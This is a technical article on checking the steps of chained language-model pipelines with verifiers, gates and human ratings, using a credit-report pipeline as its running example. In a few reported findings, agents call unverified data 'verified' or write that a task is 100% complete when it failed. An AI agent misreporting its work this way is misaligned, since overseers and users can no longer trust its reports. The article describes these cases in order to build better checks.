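# Checking the steps of chained language model tasks with verifier models and human ratings

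## Why errors build up in a chain, and what a check can do

Developers often split a large language model task into a chain of smaller ones, where each model call works from the output of an earlier call. The calls may follow a fixed script, or an agent (a model that picks its own next action and uses tools) may decide their order as it goes. Either way, an early mistake becomes input for the calls after it.

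A pipeline might use four model calls to turn a company's annual filing into a short credit report. The first call extracts revenue, operating profit, interest expense, total debt and equity from the filing. The second computes ratios from these figures, the third writes a report around the ratios, and the fourth reviews the draft. If the first call reads total debt from last year's column, and debt was lower then, the second call will compute a debt-to-equity ratio that is too low even though its division is correct. The report will then understate the company's debt. If the fourth call receives only the draft, it will find no inconsistency among the numbers.

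A step is the smallest part of a chain that someone checks on its own, so the extraction could count as one step or as five, one for each figure. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a step or a result is correct. Here it could be a second model that compares the debt figure with the page it came from, or a few lines of code that test whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. A gate is a check that a step's output must pass before the next step uses it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a model writing an outline that must meet certain criteria before another call writes the document. A human rating is a person's judgment of a step or result, such as an accountant marking the debt figure wrong.

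The word "chaining" goes back to *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), which took the idea from crowdsourcing, where requesters had long split jobs among workers and had already seen errors cascade. In its study of 20 people, participants got better results with a chain about 82% of the time, and one of the available building blocks was a classification step that could serve as a validation check. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described chains as probabilistic programs and attached a verifier's verdict to each reasoning step, so that the program could search for answers whose every step passes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued more broadly for supervising the process as well as the result, because the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to learn from, and a system that optimises an outcome measure may end up gaming it. To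 supervise the process, someone must first break the task into short pieces that make sense on their own. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tried this at Ought on questions about scientific papers. They traced wrong answers to the failing step, reworked that step and ran the chain again. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%, though the developers could consult the right answers as they worked, which isn't possible in a live pipeline.

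### The arithmetic of independent errors

If each step is correct with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before it, and nothing later repairs a wrong step, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a 20-step chain succeeds about 67% of the time, and a 50-step chain about 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a chain can have before its success rate falls to a given level *s*. This length is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy of each step. For a 50% chance of success, it is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

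A gate can therefore be worth adding. If it catches three wrong steps in four, and we generously assume that a second attempt always fixes them, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.5% and the 50-step chain succeeds about 78% of the time. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models such pipelines mathematically. In its model, a check stops errors that a step would inherit but not new errors that the step itself makes, so even perfect gates leave some wrong results at the end. In the filing pipeline, flawless checks on the figures and ratios would not catch a sentence that the writing step invents, so the last step needs its own check.

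### How real chains depart from the formula

Errors cluster in certain runs. Suppose one filing in ten is a bad scan on which each step fails 20% of the time, and no step ever fails on the other nine. Average accuracy per step is 98%, and a 20-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. That is more often than if the same errors were spread evenly across filings, because many of them fall in runs that have already failed. But clustering may make the check less reliable, because a verifier that reads the same scan may misread the same figures.

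Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the chat history. The more of a model's past answers were wrong, the more often it erred at turn 100, and larger models still had this problem. Reasoning before each answer fixed it, and the accuracy of the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 held steady even when every past answer was wrong. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could sum 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the independence formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps, so an error rate of 2%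 is far too pessimistic for some kinds of step.

Other errors do no harm, or a later step repairs them. A wrong share count does not matter if no ratio uses it, and a model given a profit margin of 400% at the writing step may recheck the filing. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, 55,000 procedures in all, in which each step combined earlier values by a single operation. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Among the ten models that usually wrote out their working, the share of steps before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. But for seven of those models, 12–20% of procedures ended in the right answer despite a wrong step. Some of the steps marked wrong were probably only rounded differently, since the researchers allowed a deviation of only 0.1%. With a 1% allowance,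 one model's share of steps before the first error rose from 52% to 85%.

The formula fits these results badly. An accuracy of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate almost no 95-step procedure would succeed. Part of the gap comes from averaging over very unequal models, two of which scored near zero at every length. Many failures were also not arithmetic errors. Of the incorrect outputs at 95 steps, 43% contained no readable answer, which is about the easiest failure for a program to catch.

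How the chain runs matters as much as how long it is. One of the 15 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lost more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and the longest procedures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the same model compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers exactly from call to call. If each call is 99% reliable, the formula predicts success in about 14% of runs. The model got the hash right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs never produced a hash, but some of those were aborted development runs, so the real success rate is between 20% and 62%. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and no successful run did. A program that counts rounds would have caught all seven.

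Arithmetic is a convenient test because every step has one right value. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the best measurement for ordinary documents. The researchers took real documents from 52 fields and paired each editing instruction with its inverse, for example splitting a ledger into files by expense category and then merging the files in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so they could score the damage without a reference answer. They tested 19 models on chains of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 100 means no loss. The last column shows the loss from the first two edits, compounded ten times.

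| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

Loss slows as the chain gets longer, and a short test doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on a long chain. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 start with about the same score but finish 16 points apart. Individual runs decline less smoothly than these averages. About 80% of the total loss came from single round trips in which the score fell by 10 points or more, while the score barely changed in other rounds. A verifier that detected only these large drops would therefore address most of the total loss, but it would have to read the content. Weaker models mostly dropped material, which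 counting rows can detect, but the strongest models mostly kept the material and got it wrong. Earnings statements, which are similar to the filing in the example, were among the harder documents. Python code was the only field where most models lost almost nothing.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the same team added that the benchmark is a stress test with little checking between steps, and that production systems can reduce the loss with verification loops. Newer models still have this problem. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes with connected mechanical stages, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool.

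### Verdict against truth

A verifier can reject a correct step or pass a wrong one, and these errors cause different problems. The table below covers 1,000 steps, of which 925 are correct. The verifier passes 96% of the correct steps and catches about 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Step is correct | Step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the step | 888 | 56 (false acceptances) |
| Verifier fails the step | 37 (false rejections) | 19 |

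The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps that the verifier passes, here 56 of 75, or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct steps that it fails, here 37 of 925, or 4%. Precision of acceptance is the share of accepted steps that are correct, here 888 of 944, or 94%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how many of the steps were correct to begin with.

This verifier gives the right verdict on 907 of 1,000 steps, so its developer could truthfully call it 90% accurate. A verifier that passed every step without checking would be right 92.5% of the time. Checking raises the share of correct steps among those passed only from 92.5% to 94%, and two of every three rejected steps are correct. If 98% of steps were correct, as in the arithmetic above, a verifier that passed everything would be 98% accurate.

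These figures are plausible. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 models to judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier and judged only one kind of task, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a verifier in use today would perform. Overall accuracy can still hide a verifier's missed errors when errors are rare, because they make up only a small share of the cases.

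*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore favours averaging the share of correct items passed and the share of wrong items caught. By that measure, the verifier in the table scores about 61% and the one that passes everything scores 50%. A related mistake is to treat a verifier's pass rate as a measure of the work's quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a verifier that passes everything gives the work a perfect score, however many items are wrong.

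When a verifier accepts a wrong step, the error carries into later steps, while a false rejection leads to a second attempt or takes up a person's time. But even a low rate of false rejection adds up over a long chain. If a verifier wrongly rejects 4% of correct steps, independently each time, about 87% of flawless 50-step chains will have at least one step rejected.

### Three jobs for human ratings

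Calculating any number in that table requires knowing which steps are correct. A program can determine this for some steps. For the rest, we rely on human ratings, which have three separate uses.

One way to check the steps is to train a verifier. Dohan and colleagues describe training data in which each example has a question, a line of reasoning, an answer, and a label for whether the reasoning is valid and the answer correct. The label covers the reasoning because models sometimes reach a right answer for a wrong reason.

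Human ratings can also be used to measure a verifier's error rates, as Jain and colleagues did with the experts' ratings. The rated steps should be ones the verifier did not train on, or its error rates will look better than they are. They should also include plenty of wrong steps. A random sample of 100 steps from a chain in which 98% of steps are correct contains about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate the rate of false acceptance.

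Finally, a person can decide a live case. Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they run into an obstacle. Sending a step to a person in this way is called escalation. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the chain waits while the person reviews the step. All three jobs draw on the same limited human time. Rating the feedback from just five additional models took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 person-hours.

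## Dividing the task into checkable steps and placing the checks

Each unit to be checked should be small enough for a verifier to judge from the evidence it has, and large enough to make a claim that can be right or wrong. A verifier asked whether a whole credit report is accurate can easily miss one bad figure among dozens of figures and inferences. Checking whether the balance sheet on page 61 gives total debt as $4.2 billion is easy if the verifier has that page. The number 4.2 alone would be too small a unit because it makes no claim.

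### Choosing the unit

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea of breaking a task into many small, mostly independent ones. They are rarely fully independent when the task involves a text, because the pieces of a text depend on each other. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) sets four conditions for a checkable claim: it can't be split further without losing meaning, it keeps the sense of the original, it can be settled by evidence, and it can be judged without the surrounding text. "Operating profit fell 12%" fails the last condition because it names neither the company nor the year, so a verifier might well confirm it from the wrong column of a table.

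The units being checked can be too large or too small. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the verifier tended to pass it even when the evidence supported only some of the parts. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which checks maths solutions step by step, joins any step shorter than 12 tokens to its neighbour so that each unit contains enough to judge.

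The best step size also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) put one, two, four or more facts into each claim and measured how confident several small verifiers were. A Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence was most confident with one fact at a time, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident with about four. The researchers then trained a splitter to cut claims to whatever size made the verifier most confident. On claims from Perplexity's answers, this raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. But tuning for confidence is risky. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, again with retrieved evidence, the trained splitter produced slightly higher confidence than a fixed splitting prompt but much lower accuracy (65% against 89%). Anyone adjusting the step size therefore needs some labelled steps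 to check accuracy.

Splitting sometimes isn't worth the money. In *MiniCheck* (2024), breaking claims into their two to four component facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. But those claims were short, and splitting seems to matter more as the material gets longer. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues had models check triangles of sums, in which neighbouring numbers are added together, row by row, until one number is left. Half of the triangles contained one wrong digit. They scored each method on how often it passed clean triangles and how often it located the error in faulty ones. With a single addition to check, three of the four models did about as well reading everything at once as checking piece by piece, while the smallest did clearly worse reading everything at once. With eight starting numbers, and so 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B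 scored 49.5 out of 100 when it read the whole calculation and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time with only its two input numbers.

Written reasoning is harder to divide into steps because it is often unclear which earlier statements a sentence relies on. Fang and colleagues therefore used whole paragraphs as units and showed the verifier everything before the paragraph being checked. On solutions to olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 55.0% of faulty solutions, compared with 22.4% when it read each solution in one go. But it passed only 79.9% of the correct solutions, down from 90.0%, since every additional check is another chance to reject correct work. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar gain in finding errors, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell further, from 90.0% to 64.6%. This tradeoff isn't inevitable, as Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model tested, improved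 on both measures. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats the interval between checks as a setting to tune for each model and task, since frequent checks stop bad work early but use more compute.

### What happens when scores are multiplied

The obvious way to score a whole chain is to multiply a verifier's probabilities that each step is correct, but this can go wrong. *Checking reasoning steps*, a chapter of Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition Primer*, gives an example. The problem is to find how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen" batches and 16 people share them equally. For each step of a solution, the program prompts a model with the problem, the solution up to that point, and a yes-or-no question about whether the latest step is correct, assuming that the previous ones are. The step's score is the probability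 that the model gives to "Yes".

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| So the answer is 6 per person | 0.83 |

All four steps are correct, but the product of their probabilities is 0.18. A rule that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept each step but reject the solution if applied to the product. As an exercise, Ought asks readers how anyone can become confident that an answer is right if neither checking the answer nor checking many steps gives a high probability.

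The chain rule of probability allows multiplying the scores without assuming that errors are independent, because each score assumes that the earlier steps are correct. But some of the scores are too low. The step 96 / 16 = 6 is clearly correct, and its score of 0.51 reflects the model's weakness at division. If the scores were calibrated, about half of all steps scoring about 0.5 would be correct. When a verifier gives middling scores to steps that are nearly always correct, each additional step lowers the product further. At the geometric mean of these four scores, 0.65, a flawless ten-step solution would score about 1%.

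A developer can check the arithmetic in the cookie problem with a calculator, which leaves only the reading of the question in doubt. For steps that no program can check, the developer can calibrate the scores against labelled steps, or stop treating the product as a probability and choose a cut-off from examples with known answers. Ought suggests resampling the weakest steps, but here that would mean redoing correct work.

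### Checking a summary claim by claim

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, multiplied scores in the same way but set the cut-off from data. One model call splits a summary into claims. A separate call for each claim compares it with the source and returns a probability that the source supports it. If the product of these probabilities falls below the cut-off, the method labels the summary as containing an unsupported claim. They set the cut-off on 1,000 labelled examples and tested the method on 4,000 others. Setting the cut-off from data corrects for scores that are consistently too low, but additional claims still lower a summary's product.

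With ChatGPT as the verifier, accuracy was 61.2% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary and 71.2% when it checked each claim separately. A single prompt that asked ChatGPT to list and verify all the claims got 63.3%, so most of the gain came from giving each claim its own call. GPT-4 barely improved, from 75.5% to 76.2%, in line with the *MiniCheck* result.

The checks were then used to repair summaries. Models summarized eight abstracts to answer each of 200 research questions, and the verifier compared every cited sentence with the abstracts it cited. One summary said a study had found that British family doctors who held their own budgets got shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract said only that the study had investigated the question. The program gave the model the critiques of any unsupported sentences and asked it to revise its summary. If the verifier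 found no errors, the summary was left unchanged.

| Model | Unsupported claims per summary, before → after | Summaries with at least one flagged claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

Elicit's *Factored Verification*, a short post on the same work, reports an average reduction of 35%, excluding Claude Instant. Asking GPT-4 to critique and revise its whole summary, without separate checks, raised the number of unsupported claims by 37%. The post attributes the difference partly to leaving error-free summaries unchanged, because a model told to correct itself also changes true statements.

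These improvements are probably real, but the numbers overstate them. The same kind of check both guided the revision and counted the errors afterwards, so a revision that merely passed the check would look like an improvement. The claim counts in the table are also estimates. Elicit reviewed about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with only 66% of the verdicts that a claim was unsupported, so it reduced all the counts, from before and after revision, by a third. It agreed with every verdict that a claim was supported, but this doesn't establish that the false acceptance rate is near zero. Elicit reports that people in its validation sample at first missed more than half of the real errors, and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. If the model had also missed an error, these reviewers might well not have found it.

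### Errors that change form along the chain

Elicit's verifier always had access to the source. In a longer chain, later steps often receive only the previous step's output. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how this affects errors, using a pipeline much like the one for the credit report. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company filing, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer produces a narrative, and a reviewer looks for inconsistencies without access to the filing. They planted 346 numeric errors across 140 questions, all directly after extraction, shifting dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

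They then checked each stage for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o acted as an auditor, judging what looked suspicious without a source to check against. A program compared the figures with reference values, including the researcher agent's original, undamaged output.

| Output checked | GPT-4o without the source | Program with reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Ratios and changes | 60.4% | 73.1% |
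| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

A checker can easily look up an inflated cost figure before the analyst turns it into "costs rose 8.3%". After that, the checker has to work backwards to find the error, and once the writer has attributed the rise to supply chain problems, it sounds like an ordinary finding. At the end of the chain, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors. A better model helps with the early stages. Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of the errors in the extracted figures, still without seeing the source. It found nearly all the wrong percentages but missed about one in seven wrong dollar amounts, because a plausible amount doesn't look wrong. The study reports no false alarm rate for any of these models, and a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

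The second half of the study tested gates. Without any check, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a gate after every handoff. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a developer verifies at all.

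The experiment cannot support so strong a claim. The gates were programs that compared figures with reference values. A live pipeline has no such values, which is why it needs the extraction step. A real gate could compare each figure with its page in the filing, but it would make mistakes that the programs could not. Only one of the 266 gate interventions affected a correct value, and a model reading a bad scan would do worse. The end check was designed to detect errors but not correct them, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no check is presumably variation between runs. A fair comparison would have used an end check that sent faulty reports back with the right figures. That check could have caught many errors, since the program in the first experiment still found 67% of the errors in finished reports.

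Planting all the errors at extraction also favoured the first gate, which came directly after that step, when every error was still in its plainest form. That gate would not check a figure that the writer invented later.

The three gates also overlapped heavily in the errors they caught. Individually they caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, and together they caught 76.9%. If they had missed errors independently of each other, only 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or about 11%, would have escaped all three, and they would have caught 89%. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only about 5 of those. This makes sense because the gates are three copies of one matching program, so the others will also mishandle a number format that the first mishandles.

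The second gate may still have been useful. The first gate flagged three in four errors, yet 70.2% of all the errors still appeared in the analyst's output. After the second gate, only 24.6% appeared in the writer's output. Repeating the correction may have caused this drop, but there was no run with the first gate alone to test that. The third gate's low rate is also hard to interpret, because most of the errors were gone by then.

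The next agent did not always apply a gate's correction. In 87 of the 266 catches, the gate flagged the wrong value and supplied the right one, but the next agent only removed the wrong value, leaving a gap in the report where the number should have been. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for lower quality scores, 3.93 out of 5 with gates against 4.44 with the end check. But the end check couldn't change a report, and its score was still about 0.3 higher than the 4.16 for the pipeline without any checks, so a difference of that size seems to be noise. The gaps still matter, and Singh and Pawar sensibly suggest putting the right value directly into the next agent's input instead of attaching a note about it.

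### Where real faults enter

Experiments with planted errors can't show where errors start naturally. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions, to find the earliest fault in each run that contributed to the failure. A model, Claude, did all the annotation from a written protocol, and the study gives no figure for agreement with human annotators. However, 88 of the runs already had a human label marking the decisive mistake, which allows a partial check. Claude's starting point was within one step of that label in 59% of these runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually placed the fault earlier, often in a plan or a list of facts used in the decisive step.

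The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run and surfaced after another 67% of the run's length. In 13 runs, the fault was present before the work began, mostly because a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the question. Catching that error required comparing the team's question with the user's, because checks on the team's reasoning would have missed it.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

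The sample contains only failed runs, so it mostly leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore evidence, and the sample can't show how often a stricter check would have interrupted a run that was going well. The 72% is more useful because it suggests that in most failures, a separate verifier would have had evidence to work with if it had read what the working agents had already retrieved. Claude judged that such a verifier could have addressed 74% of the failures, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67%, but nobody reran the agents to test this.

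In 34 runs, the system detected a problem and responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically relied on the same false assumption as the old one.

### Writing the check along with the plan

Whoever plans a step is well placed to say what its output must satisfy. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, a system built on this idea. GPT-4.1 splits the task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes checks for them, either as Python tests or as instructions for a verifier model. The cheaper GPT-4o mini carries out the subtasks. Each subtask must pass all its checks, and after three failed attempts GPT-4.1 writes a new plan. The paper compares VERIMAP with a system that uses the same models and a generic verifier, which checks each output only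 against the subtask's instruction.

The VERIMAP paper gives an example from algebra. The task was to find any value of *x* for which (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0 is false for every *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so GPT-4o mini gave both as answers. But the numerator is also zero at *x* = −2, and the equation holds for every *a* at that value. The generic verifier checked only against the previous step and accepted both values. VERIMAP's plan passed the original equation to the next subtask with a Python test, which exposed the mistake.

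VERIMAP solved 40.5% of the tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, compared with 28.4% with the generic verifier. On olympiad maths, it solved 41.2%, compared with 29.0%. But a single GPT-4.1 agent solved 36.5% of the programming tasks and 40.8% of the maths problems, so on maths VERIMAP was barely better than using the stronger model alone.

The paper's figures for verifier errors appear to be shares of all tasks, since that reading fits the accuracies. If so, the generic verifier passed all 53 wrong programs in BigCodeBench-Hard. The planned checks passed only 17 of 44 wrong programs, but they also failed 16 of the 30 correct ones. On the olympiad problems, the planned checks passed about 94% of wrong answers. A planner can write a decent test for a program before the program exists. For a hard maths problem, it can require a whole number or a simplified fraction,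 but it has no correct answer to compare against, and wrong answers usually have the right format too.

### Placing a limited number of checks

The benefit of a gate is roughly the chance that the step is wrong, times the chance that the gate catches the error and someone repairs it, times the harm the error would otherwise do. The gate's net value is this benefit minus the resources the check uses and the loss from rejecting correct steps. Wang and colleagues' study is relevant to where errors start, and Singh and Pawar's to where they are easiest to catch.

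*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much errors at different steps reduce a workflow's final accuracy. In more than 100 workflows, the researchers damaged one step at a time by altering its instructions, removing its context or replacing its output, then ran the remaining steps. Accuracy fell most when the last step was damaged, followed by the first. Errors in the middle mattered least because later steps often repaired them, but a middle step that combined many inputs was riskier than one with few. Given a fixed budget for checks, *Sherlock* therefore prioritizes the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. This placement did better than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget.

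Singh and Pawar would instead start by checking the first handoff, but their errors all began at extraction and their end check couldn't repair anything. The experiments in *Sherlock* measure the effect of an error at each position, but not how often errors occur there. For most chains, it seems reasonable to check both ends before the middle.

Checks written in ordinary code should come before any of this, because they use little of the budget. *VReAct* (2026) argues for a few hundred lines of such code that check an agent's work without any model calls. The agent then either returns an answer that passed named checks or stops and reports which check failed. In the filing pipeline, code can recompute every ratio and test whether each number in the report appears in the extracted data, which would catch a figure that the writer made up. Code can also catch failures unrelated to reasoning.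 Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 runs from one system in their source data, a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

The first paid check should go at the step where the chain reads its sources, and the verifier or rater should have those sources. If one agent passes instructions to another, the sources include the original task. A check at the end also needs the sources, because without them it can only confirm that the report is internally consistent.

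It also helps to place a check before any step that uses a lot of compute or can't be undone. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns word problems into optimisation models, runs its checks before coding and debugging, and the checks use far fewer tokens than those later stages. Actions such as payments must be checked before they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a full plan, checks on each action just before it runs, and reviews of the finished record, which come too late to prevent harm. Where a step is easy to undo, later steps can start before its check finishes. Ro and colleagues let later steps run while the verifier was still working and rolled them back if it rejected the earlier step, which cut the average time to a verified result by 22% to 49%.

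A second check should use a different method or different evidence from the first, because another copy of the same check will mostly miss the same errors.

Even a good check may help less than doing the work more carefully. In one of the mathematical models in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), each handoff has a fixed token budget that covers a summary, the next agent's work, the verifier and one retry. A check is sure to help only if the step then fails no more often than it would have if the agent had used the verifier's and the retry's tokens for the work itself. For example, if doubling the extraction model's token budget cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a verifier that uses as many tokens as that increase has to bring the rate down to 0.5% or lower.

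Developers can replace these defaults with measurements from their own pipeline by planting known errors at every step and counting how many reach the final result. Some of the planted errors should be small, because Singh and Pawar shifted dollar amounts by at least 15%, and a debt figure mistakenly taken from last year's column may be off by much less.

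## Collecting human ratings and using them to repair steps

Planted errors test a check only against mistakes that someone thought to plant. Finding the mistakes a chain makes on its own requires people to rate steps from real runs. Whoever collects the ratings has to choose the steps, word the question, decide what the raters see, get two independent ratings and settle disagreements.

### Choosing the steps

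A random sample contains few wrong steps if the chain works well, so the developer also needs a batch with more errors. Only the random sample should count towards the error rate.

Failed runs are a good place to look for wrong steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. On GAIA, a set of research questions, 63% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, compared with 12% in successful runs. But a run's result is a poor guide to any one step. On BFCL, a test of tool use, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct.

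Reviewing only failed runs can't reveal runs that were wrongly passed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a human review of GPT-5.5's failed runs on 165 web tasks, which a program had scored by fixed rules. Across four settings, reviewers found 47 runs that had done what the task asked, for example by giving a correct answer in a format the program didn't accept. Their corrections raised the number of successes from 192 to 239, so the program had rejected about 20% of the successful runs, assuming it was right about the ones it passed. Nobody reviewed the passed runs to check that assumption, so the corrections could only raise the agent's score.

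Removing runs that no agent could have completed also saves time. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers of computer-using agents, used a filter to discard runs with network failures or anti-bot blocks before anyone rated them.

### Wording the question

The question "Is this step correct?" doesn't settle how to rate a step that neither helps nor harms. Fan and colleagues let raters mark each step as correct, neutral or wrong. A step is neutral, for example, if the agent tries a valid web address and gets an error page. *CUARewardBench* (2025) left most redundant actions unlabelled, because they did less harm than wrong actions and raters found them much harder to identify reliably.

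Raters also need a rule for steps that build on an earlier mistake. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, every step that depends on a wrong one is also wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the filing pipeline, a rater following this rule would mark the debt-to-equity ratio wrong even though the division is right. This label is the right one for deciding whether the next step can rely on the number. To find which step to repair, raters should judge each step given its inputs, since otherwise one misread figure looks like several separate failures.

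*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for a verifier that judges web-browsing agents, and scores runs so that an early error isn't penalized again later. Raters judged separately whether the agent had acted well and whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that reports a login wall it can't get past may have acted well without completing the task.

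### What the raters see, and who settles disagreements

Raters often see the agent's own account of its work as well as the step's sources, and they should treat that account with suspicion. Gan and colleagues ranked the evidence from the state of the website and the screenshots down to the agent's notes, which could never override the rest. In seven of the 102 failed runs in their best setting, the agent had written in its notes that the task was 100% complete.

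A plausible method can mislead raters too. A rater in Rosset and colleagues' study described an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the rater was inclined to trust its result, but the list showed a cheaper car.

Fan and colleagues gave their raters official solutions and labels from three models, because raters in pilot studies had disagreed too much on complicated tasks. The final human labels matched each model's on only 67–72% of steps, so the raters were not simply copying. But two raters who see the same suggestions are not fully independent, which probably raised their agreement.

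After the two raters have rated the steps separately, they can discuss any they disagree on, as in *AgentProcessBench*, or a third person can decide. The developer should keep the original ratings, because they are needed to measure how often the raters agreed. Using more raters takes more time. *OSReward* used three for every run plus a further review, and the whole effort took about 800 hours. The third person may also have a lot of work. For their tests at Ought, Reppert and colleagues had two hired workers write a reference answer for each question and a trusted colleague produce the final version. The colleague usually had to make substantial changes, and the team still found errors in the answers later.

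### Five kinds of rating

Raters can do more than mark a step right or wrong. Feedback formats differ in cost and in how developers can use them.

| Format | The rater's work | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, for every step | One short judgment per step | Training a verifier and calculating its false acceptance and false rejection rates |
| First error | Reading until the first mistake that matters | Finding the step to repair |
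| Error type | Choosing from a list for each error | Choosing a repair, and finding a verifier's blind spots |
| Written correction | Finding, explaining and fixing the error | Repairing the step, and giving a model examples to learn from |
| Pairwise preference | Comparing two versions | Training a model to rank attempts |

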